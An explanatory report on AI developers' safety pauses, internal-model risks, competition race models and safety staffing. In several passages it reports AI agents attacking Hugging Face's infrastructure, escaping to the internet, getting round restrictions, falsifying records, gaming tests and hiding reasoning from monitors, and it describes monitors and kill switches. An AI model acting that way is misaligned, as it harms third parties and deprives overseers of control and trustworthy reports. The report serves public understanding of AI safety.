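During that second pause OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told NPR that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company had good reason to be wary, because persistence was also one of the qualities it had trained into the model that attacked Hugging Face. Customers want an agent that keeps working when a task gets difficult, but persistence can also lead it to look for a way round a restriction.

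Some of the emergency measures became standing rules. As of November, OpenAI still banned live internet access in frontier training, and it had introduced safety cases and begun monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. These rules address the failures of July and September, but outsiders can't yet judge how well they work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room. OpenAI also hasn't said how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

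Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. But it saw no need for a general halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed it did not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have swapped roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public.

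Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. Anthropic's later delay to pre-training was a separate decision.

The pauses are evidence that a large AI developer can sometimes put safety ahead of speed. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned release, and its August pause came while Anthropic was arguing that a general pause was unnecessary.

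Critics can reply that OpenAI introduced basic protections only after its agents had harmed somebody else. It could have known before the Hugging Face break-in that a model told to hack things should have no route to the internet. Its staff had seen agents find such a route in May, and the company could have extended the monitoring it already had to more research jobs.

The order of events supports the critics about July, since OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company and that company had gone public. Later events favour OpenAI more. In August it slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, rather than in response to an attack. In September it stopped its most advanced training after a much smaller escape, then held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. OpenAI seems to have become more willing to stop,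 but it made these decisions within three months of a very public failure, so they are weaker evidence of what it would do once the attention had passed.

### Models that never leave the company

Much of this caution concerns whether to release a model to the public, but Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, also worry about what happens before release. At a briefing reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Chan said that models inside the companies often have not been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He also thought the evaluations companies publish might not reflect how they actually use the models. Chan and Manning have ties to the industry, and had just published a paper on automated AI research whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

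The summer's incidents support only part of their criticism. Chan suggested that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, but he did not identify a case. In the July break-in and Anthropic's three cases, the companies had switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do. Outsiders can learn little from those cases about the safeguards on a model that an employee uses for everyday work.

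OpenAI had already built protections for some of that work. After a model misbehaved during internal use, the company added a monitor that could pause a session and alert the employee. When OpenAI replayed some of the sessions with misbehavior, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but the replay covered only a small set of cases, and the employee could still let the model continue.

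Chan's criticism is stronger when applied to research models. OpenAI acknowledges in its August report that research jobs often lack the safeguards it uses for customers. After the break-in, it reran ExploitGym with the software and instructions from its customer products, and found that these could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests on models it uses internally but never intends to release.

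Anthropic also relies on models that the public can't use. In August Axios reported that staff were using Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic described Model 2 in its risk report and said that training exploratory models it does not plan to release is a normal part of its research. A model withheld from the public could still misuse the company's own systems.

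Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported on 24 November that employees at both companies shared some of these worries. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, their two main concerns are that reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its tests and get round restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully".

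Some of the employees thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, another option was to offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

Axios's two dozen sources are anonymous and too few to show what most employees think. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, but a fear about future decisions is not evidence that anyone has already skipped a safety step. The technical concerns are better supported by the falsified records that METR found and by OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

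OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports that last point, since OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

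## Whether competition makes developers less careful

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can slow down while its rivals carry on, but not whether OpenAI would have been more careful from the start without rivals. Researchers can't test that directly, so they use mathematical models of races and data from other fields in which people compete to be first. Most of the models imply that having a rival makes a developer less careful, but whether five developers are worse than two depends on the model.

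### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, which later papers still cite, of several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the winner causes a disaster.

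A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's ability, and that the best team is ahead of the second by D. How safe the leader can be depends on what the second team would do:

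1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can draw level by choosing s − D.
2. If the second team wins that way, its AI succeeds with probability s − D, so winning is worth s − D to it.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team.
4. The second team is indifferent when s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e. If it were any safer than D/e, the second team would cut its own safety and overtake, while a lower level would add unnecessary risk. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that, at that point, the gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

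If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The second team would have to drop its safety level to 0.2 to catch up, so winning would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as conceding (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by conceding.

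Adding teams makes this race more dangerous because the leader is more likely to have someone close behind. If abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). When e = 1, this gap is also the winner's average safety, which is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following averages for the same spread of abilities.

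| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Only its own ability | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Everyone's ability | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

These numbers are useful for some comparisons but not as forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure a company's enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, when everyone's ability is public, halving the enmity between five teams makes the race about as safe as removing three of them.

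Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when nobody knows anything about anyone's ability. But AI developers know a good deal about their own models, so the last two rows of the table matter more in practice. In those rows, telling rivals how strong you are makes no difference to safety between bitter enemies and improves it when enmity is moderate. This mildly supports Zarkesh's view that Anthropic should have welcomed OpenAI's publication of its training figures. However, if abilities differ much more widely than in the table, the race is safer when each team keeps its ability to itself.

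The model also depends on the assumption that caution slows developers down, and some safety steps slow them far more than others. Holding back a finished AI model can use up months of a lead, as it did when Anthropic delayed Mythos. Publishing a report on completed tests takes very little time. Competition is therefore a plausible reason to release an AI model early, but a weak explanation for Google's late model card if, as Google said, the tests were already done.

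### Racing at an expected loss

In the 2013 model, a team chooses only how careful to be. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask how companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. AGI means systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.

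Their working paper assumes that being first to build AGI is extremely valuable and that unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe that harms every company, including those that lose the race. In its model, the industry's total resources are fixed. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of being first. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

If the same pool of resources is divided among more companies, each puts a larger share of what it has into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number, the companies keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the company that builds it.

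An example with made-up numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe is worth −30 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is one half whoever builds it. Building AGI then has an expected value of 5 − 15 = −10. Leaving it to a rival has an expected value of −15, because the company faces the same risk with no chance of gaining the 10. Each company would therefore rather build AGI than let the other do so, even though both would prefer that nobody built it.

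This is one explanation for how executives can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support regulation because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. OpenAI made a similar argument for common standards after its September pause.

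But the excuse works only if the danger would be the same without the company. If one company's exit eased the pressure on the rest enough to lower the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 30%, its expected loss from staying out would be 9, less than the 10 it expects to lose by building AGI. A company that says "someone else would do it anyway" therefore has to show that someone else would do it just as soon and just as dangerously. That is more plausible for a small developer than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

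### What a promise to slow down can do

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes make the race safer by credibly committing to go more slowly. Its rivals then have less reason to fear losing, so they can put more of their resources into safety, and all the companies may end up better off. But a company that persuaded its rivals to relax would be tempted to speed up again, so a published policy that it can rewrite whenever it likes gives them little reassurance.

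In the 2013 model, however, a small promise can make the race more dangerous. In the earlier example of two teams with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.4. If the leader irrevocably promises 0.5 instead, the second team overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.3. If the leader promises complete safety, the second team still wins, but it can do so with a safety level just under 0.8. Everyone is then much safer, although the leader has given up first place.

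Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because it feared that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In this example, that fear is justified for a modest promise but not for a very large one. The very large promise helps only if the second team also wants to avoid a disaster and uses the extra time to be careful. A rival that thinks the danger is imaginary would take the lead and skip the precautions.

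The two models differ here because they treat a small advantage differently. In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, so a leader that slows down slightly too much loses everything. In the 2026 model, going faster only improves a company's chances, so a company can slow down a little and still have a chance of winning. The second assumption seems closer to today's market, in which several developers sell frontier models at the same time.

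### More rivals and less risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful but riskier. If any player loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and those with stronger technology have a better chance of winning it.

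A developer with no rivals would win anyway, so it has no reason to take the risk. The outcome is least safe with two developers and becomes safer as more join. Each extra rival makes it less likely that a slightly stronger product will beat all the others, so a developer gains less from taking more risk, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for it.

Polborn works through an example in which the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. When a small advantage makes a moderate difference to who wins, his formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players and 4.5% with five. When a small advantage matters ten times as much by his measure, the chances rise to about 42% and 32%. In this example, the chance of catastrophe depends much more on how decisive a small advantage is than on the number of players.

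Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied countries racing to adopt a dangerous military technology and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. For AI, how much a small lead matters is a better guide to the danger than any fixed rule about the number of companies. A developer can take an extra month if second place still brings in billions of dollars, but a month could seem too long if the first company to automate its own research would leave everyone else behind.

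The models give different results because adding companies has a different effect in each. In the 2026 paper, extra companies divide a fixed pool of resources and shift more of it towards speed. In Polborn's earlier paper, extra companies make it harder for anyone to win by taking a little more risk. Neither result is wrong, but a government would need to know which effect is stronger before using either one to choose the number of AI developers.

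Polborn's earlier model also predicts that in any stable outcome, every player chooses the same restrictions, and the most reckless player determines how strict they can be. But the Future of Life Institute's grades for 2026 range from C+ for Anthropic to a fail for xAI. The grades are an imperfect test because they measure paperwork as well as practice, but companies ought to look more alike if competition alone determined how careful they were.

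### Customers, courts and other companies' mistakes

None of these race models includes customers who pay more for a reliable product. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper, objected that teams will need at least some safety for their AI to work in the real world. The objection holds for many everyday failures. A company choosing a coding assistant will avoid one that deletes its files, so OpenAI and Anthropic have good commercial reasons to compete on preventing that.

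Customers have much less reason to pay for protection they can't see or that mainly benefits strangers. A bank using an AI model to write software gains nothing obvious from a month of testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Competition could therefore make products more reliable while leaving developers too little time to test for the risk of rare disasters. This explanation would fit the evidence better than the claim that competition damages every kind of safety, but it hasn't been tested in any of the formal models examined here.

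Customers can also push developers to be less careful. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) points out that the large developers need to stop customers moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run and which some customers think are safer. Investors also expect frequent improvements from these companies, and Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years. Mills mentions that legal liability could counter these pressures, since a company may be more careful if it has to pay for the damage it causes.

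Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, include liability in a model of two companies deciding when to release an AI product. Each company can release its product immediately or test it for a period first. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. If a product turns out to be unsafe, the company can withdraw it to prevent further harm.

This competition can produce a race to the bottom, in which both companies release too early. The race is more likely when the first company to release gains a large advantage and when the two products are similar. If both products use similar methods and one is safe, the other probably is too, so a company that waits can expect to face a strong rival that already has most of the customers.

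But competition can also make companies wait. When tests are unreliable and the products are very similar, a company can let its rival release first and see what goes wrong. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, companies in the model go from releasing early to waiting for a rival. Eventually neither releases anything in the first period, whether they compete or cooperate, and each tests its product before deciding whether to release it. Choi and colleagues count some of the waiting as a loss because the companies would earn more together if both released at once and learned from the results, but waiting might also spare people harm from an unsafe release.

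Anthropic did learn from a rival's mistake in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to examine its own cybersecurity tests. But the model's assumption that a company can withdraw a dangerous product fits an AI system on the developer's own servers much better than one with open weights.

Choi and colleagues find that making a company pay for all the harm it causes can give it the wrong incentives, even when it has no competitors. Suppose that for every dollar of profit, customers gain two dollars of benefit that the company can't collect. The company would then make the right choice if it paid for a third of the harm, because it receives a third of the benefit. If it paid for all the harm, it would be too cautious about releases. With two companies, liability alone isn't enough, because each still wants to be first. Choi and colleagues think this may justify direct safety rules.

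In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that a race to the bottom is unlikely because the companies have better options. If two companies both expected to end up with very low safety, they could agree to publish their safety research, or even to choose at random which of them drops out. His argument shows that very low safety is not inevitable, but it works only if rivals can make and keep such agreements. We need evidence about real companies to know whether they can.

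### Rushed work in structural biology

The best evidence from a real race comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure the quality of the work separately from how famous it became.

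They wanted to compare important proteins, which many teams would want to study, with less important ones. They used facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They used predicted citations rather than actual ones because a paper may attract citations for being good. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th, in a sample of 20,434 structures.

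About 6% of the less promising structures were in a race, with more than one team working on the same protein at the same time. The share was almost four percentage points higher for the promising structures, or more than 60% higher in relative terms. Scientists finished the promising structures more than two months sooner, on projects that took 21 months on average. The promising structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to the bottom quarter.

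Important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein adjusted for the proteins' size and complexity, which made little difference. They also compared projects led by the same scientist. The difference in quality shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained clear, while the difference in speed shrank and was no longer distinguishable from chance. This weakens the case that haste explains the whole gap in quality.

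A more convincing check used structural genomics groups, which the US government funded to map a wide range of proteins. Only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's, so these scientists had less reason to worry about being first. If difficulty alone explained the lower quality of work on important proteins, these groups' work on them should have been affected as much as other scientists' work. It was affected less, which suggests competition was part of the cause.

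Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with scientists from several fields. They described a hypothetical project and randomly varied how competitive it seemed. The scientists said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when they expected more competition. People don't always do what they say they will, but this result doesn't depend on whether some proteins are harder than others.

Together, these checks make a good case that competition lowers quality. The most important projects attracted the most competition and received the least careful work. Frontier models are the equivalent in AI, since they have the largest commercial rewards and probably the greatest dangers.

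The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI. Other scientists redid many of the poor structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971. Repeating work in AI would not undo a catastrophe. AI safety also has no measure as objective as how well a protein structure fits its data.

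The scientists seem to have raced harder than the rewards justified. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. According to iSchools, 877 structural biologists overestimated both the chance of losing a race and the cost of losing it. On average, they put their own chance of losing at 27%.

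An AI developer could make the same mistake. If executives at OpenAI think that Anthropic will release a stronger model in two weeks, they may shorten a test even if the release is actually three months away. The pressure comes from what a company believes about its rivals, so a false rumour can have the same effect as a real lead.

### One project instead of several

If rivalry makes AI more dangerous, one answer is to reduce the number of competing developers, and the strictest proposals would put all frontier development into a single organisation. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI, and its member countries would ban such work everywhere else.

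Supporters of joint projects often compare them with CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries founded in 1954 to share the cost of research. But "CERN for AI" can mean two different plans. One is a shared laboratory that works alongside private companies, much like Konwinski's commons, and the other is a laboratory that replaces them. Only the second would end the race, and it would require a ban on competing private work. CERN needed no such ban because no private company was racing to build a larger particle accelerator.

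Countries also compete to develop AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take control of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, mainly because of security and competition with China. He expected something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *AI acceleration* quotes him as calling it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

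A government could also leave the companies in place but help one of them get far ahead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses another race model to show that a large enough subsidy lets one developer win while being as safe as the government wants. The 2013 model works the same way: if the leader's advantage is larger than its rival's enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still win. In practice, the favoured company might use the money to extend its lead or raise its profits instead, so the government would still need to check how the company used it.

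The models most strongly support a single worldwide project. A project limited to the United States and its allies would still have China as a rival, and replacing several companies with two national projects might achieve very little. In the 2013 model with public abilities, average safety is 0.33 both for five companies with an enmity of 0.5 and for two countries with an enmity of 1. If the governments feared each other more than the companies did, the benefit of having fewer competitors could disappear. In Polborn's 2025 model, two is the worst possible number of competitors.

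In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought argued that merging the Western projects could reduce the pressure to race, or increase it by alarming China. Forethought was also unsure how a merger would affect security, because a single project might be easier to protect but would be a more valuable target. It tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

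That objection is serious even if the people in charge mean well. With several developers, a government or company that dislikes one developer's terms can go to another. With only one, its leaders would control access to the most capable systems, and they might use those systems to influence elections, spy on opponents or resist being removed. Government control of the project would not solve this if the government itself abused it. An international project would be safer because several governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse it, but it would also make urgent decisions more slowly.

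A single project would also lose some of the checks that rivals unintentionally provide. Anthropic found its own break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one. Outside evaluators can compare one company's safeguards with another's, and customers can switch to a competitor. Researchers who distrust their managers can work elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. If only one project worked on frontier AI, anyone who left it would have to leave the field, and fewer people might risk speaking out.

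The Manhattan Project shows both the appeal and the dangers of a single project. Some of its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to an account that Polborn cites, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to stop if the chance was above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued. Nobody outside the secret project could check the calculations, although an error would have affected the whole world.

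The scientists were right that time, but American bomb designers later made a serious mistake. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times as much energy as they had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the ingredients in the fuel, would be nearly inert. A second team working with the same assumption would have made the same mistake, but a team free to use a different method might have caught it.

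Keeping several lines of research going can protect against one organisation's misjudgement. If an organisation decides that reading a model's chain of thought is the best way to catch misbehaviour, it may neglect methods that would still work once models learn to hide their reasoning. A joint project could fund competing teams, but its leadership would still decide which teams received computing power and which warnings to act on.

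Removing the rival also would not necessarily slow a project down. Fear of a German atomic bomb had been a main reason for starting the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after the Allies had strong evidence, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds after that reason was gone. By then the project had its own momentum, and the government had found other uses for the bomb.

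A less drastic option is to add a cautious public project without closing the private ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project could improve safety in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful. The University of Chicago reports that Switzerland is developing a similar model. The finding partly answers the worry that a research commons would be one more competitor, provided that the commons puts safety ahead of speed. There is also some support from the structural genomics groups, which did better work on important proteins while the other laboratories went on racing. But their funders didn't expect them to come first. If a government paid for a frontier AI project and complained whenever OpenAI released a better model, its researchers would soon be under the same pressure to compete.

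## Whether the number of safety researchers is what limits progress

A public project would also have to find safety researchers, and there are few to hire. Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reported that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so about one in thirty worked on safety.

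The companies had declined to give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety work. According to the column, Glass.ai counted generously, looking at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report bugs for a reward and safety fellows on temporary contracts.

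A search of public pages probably misses staff whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but none of them gave a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks from advanced AI as their day job. The objection is reasonable, since an engineer who maintains a sandbox contributes to safety under any job title, but outsiders can't check it until Anthropic publishes its own count.

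The best recent estimate for the rest of the world dates from September 2025. It lists about 620 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety, roughly 530 of them outside the large developers. Another 470 or so people outside those developers worked on governance, policy and advocacy. Many of these numbers are guesses based on organisations' websites, and they leave out academics who work on safety without using the label. One university researcher replied that his centre had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed.

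These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as safety work. The September estimate put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40, a third of Glass.ai's figure from six months later. Anthropic was growing quickly, but different definitions probably explain much of the gap.

Neither count fits the critics' view that a few thousand people inside the companies are trying to make AI safe. If 3,000 of the 11,000 employees were safety staff, Glass.ai must have missed seven out of every eight of them. A few thousand is a more plausible count of all the researchers and engineers at the largest developers, including those who make models more capable. Even that is uncertain, because the headcount data used in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) don't separate researchers from operations staff.

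If a few thousand safety researchers would not be enough, several hundred are not enough either. But small teams can achieve a lot. Olson notes that a core team of about a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that won DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize.

### What ten times the staff would achieve

Economists often describe research with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it like this:

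growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the research input (such as the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances. λ, or lambda, measures how much extra researchers help at any given moment.

If λ were 1, ten times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast. Economists usually put it below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With a λ of 0.5, the rate of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so ten times as many would make progress about 3.2 times as fast.

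Estimates of λ vary widely. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020), Sequeira and Neves combined published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. They also found some publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research by labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75.

| λ | Source of the figure | Output from ten times the staff | Staff needed to double output |
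|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves | 1.6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | No duplication | 10 times | 2 times |

If all 11,000 employees at the four companies switched to safety research tomorrow and were as good at it as the present 373, the number of safety researchers would rise about thirtyfold. With a λ of 0.5, their output would rise only five- to sixfold.

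The economists Ekerdt and Wu, cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that about half of the apparent duplication reflects a fall in researchers' average ability, because the most able people go into research first. A growing safety team might therefore lose less output per researcher if it recruited experienced scientists from neighbouring fields than if it lowered its hiring standard.

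Studies of universities have had mixed results. *The Emergence of Heterogeneous Scaling in Research Institutions* (2020) found that an institution's output of papers grows almost exactly in proportion to its size. But two teams that publish the same result add two papers and only one discovery, so paper counts don't measure duplication. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) found diminishing returns as a scientist's group of coauthors grew, probably because large collaborations are hard to manage.

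Better statistics alone are unlikely to settle the value of λ. Erdil and colleagues point out that researchers often don't know which input to count. For computer chess, they could count the few people working on the best programs or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software, but either count leaves out the growing computing power available for experiments. With their data, Erdil and colleagues often couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. This result probably reflects the limits of the data more than the researchers' actual effect. None of these estimates comes from AI safety, which has no agreed measure of output to use for A.

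Researchers are also interchangeable in the formula, although how much they duplicate each other's work depends on how differently they think. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026).

Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of spotting a flaw in a safety test. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will spot it 65% of the time. If all ten would miss the same things, the chance stays at 10%. Real teams fall somewhere in between, but colleagues who share managers, tools and assumptions probably miss more of the same things than strangers do. Ten researchers at a new outside group may therefore add more than ten extra people at Anthropic, if the outsiders can do the work at all.

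### Universities and the new small labs

Universities are an obvious source of independent approaches, but the large developers are hiring away their professors and students. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving academic posts, including at their own universities, for the AI labs, which they call the "Silicon Tower". They fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

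A professor who joins OpenAI still does research, and may do better work there with stronger models and more computing power. But such moves leave fewer people working independently, and the size of that loss depends on how many leave. Suppose a company and a university each have 100 safety researchers, λ is 0.5 within each group, and the groups never duplicate each other's work. Their combined output is 10 + 10 = 20. If 50 people move from the university to the company, output falls only to 19.3, a loss that the company's better equipment could easily make up. If all 100 move, it falls to 14.1.

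Real groups overlap, so the true loss would be smaller. The outside field also kept growing even as researchers left, at least until 2025. The September estimate put growth in the number of technical safety staff, most of them outside the large developers, at about 21% a year. But many of the newer organisations are nonprofits that don't train as many students as a university does.

Some researchers are instead leaving the large developers to start their own laboratories. According to Singh (2026) in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 of these "neolabs" founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Ilya Sutskever started one of the best known, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024, and it has reportedly raised $8 billion. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2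 billion and offers a tool for customising models.

Some smaller organisations are trying different approaches to safety. The start-up Conjecture has investigated AI systems that reason in ways people can follow and control. The nonprofit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence is working on safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deploying a system.

The neolabs add more variety than openness. Only slightly more than half had published any code, and that was often just a research demonstration. Safe Superintelligence also intends to make AI more capable, so it adds a competitor as well as a safety team.

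The neolabs also have little money compared with what a frontier developer spends. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, the $23 billion that all 29 neolabs raised together would cover these costs for about seven months.

### Computing power, access and ideas

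A well-staffed safety team may still lack the computing power to run the experiments it needs. Whitfill and Wu studied whether AI developers can make up for a shortage of computing power with more researchers. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the mix of staff and computing power changed with their relative prices.

The result is a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for scarce computing power, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, a developer needs both, and whichever is scarcer limits progress. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

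Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two reasonable methods. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which had become much cheaper relative to wages, and about zero when they counted experiments close in size to the best models, which had become more expensive relative to wages. They had only 27 observations, and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

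The study is mainly about making AI more capable, but its two answers may suit different kinds of safety work. A researcher studying how a small model stores facts can often replace a large experiment with a clever one, but testing whether a frontier model deceives its users requires running that model.

Other sources put more weight on computing power. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI developers are limited by computing power and not by the number of researchers. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. If that guess is right, the exponent for computing power is about 0.7. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves research staff out of its model of progress, both because this is plausible and because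 it simplifies the mathematics.

Developers still spend heavily on people. In an online reply to a critic, Whitfill cited a report in The Information that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research in 2024. A company would be unlikely to pay researchers that much if it thought they made little difference.

Safety teams also compete for computing power with colleagues who have products to launch. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, but the team still ran short. Hiring more people would have left each researcher with a smaller share.

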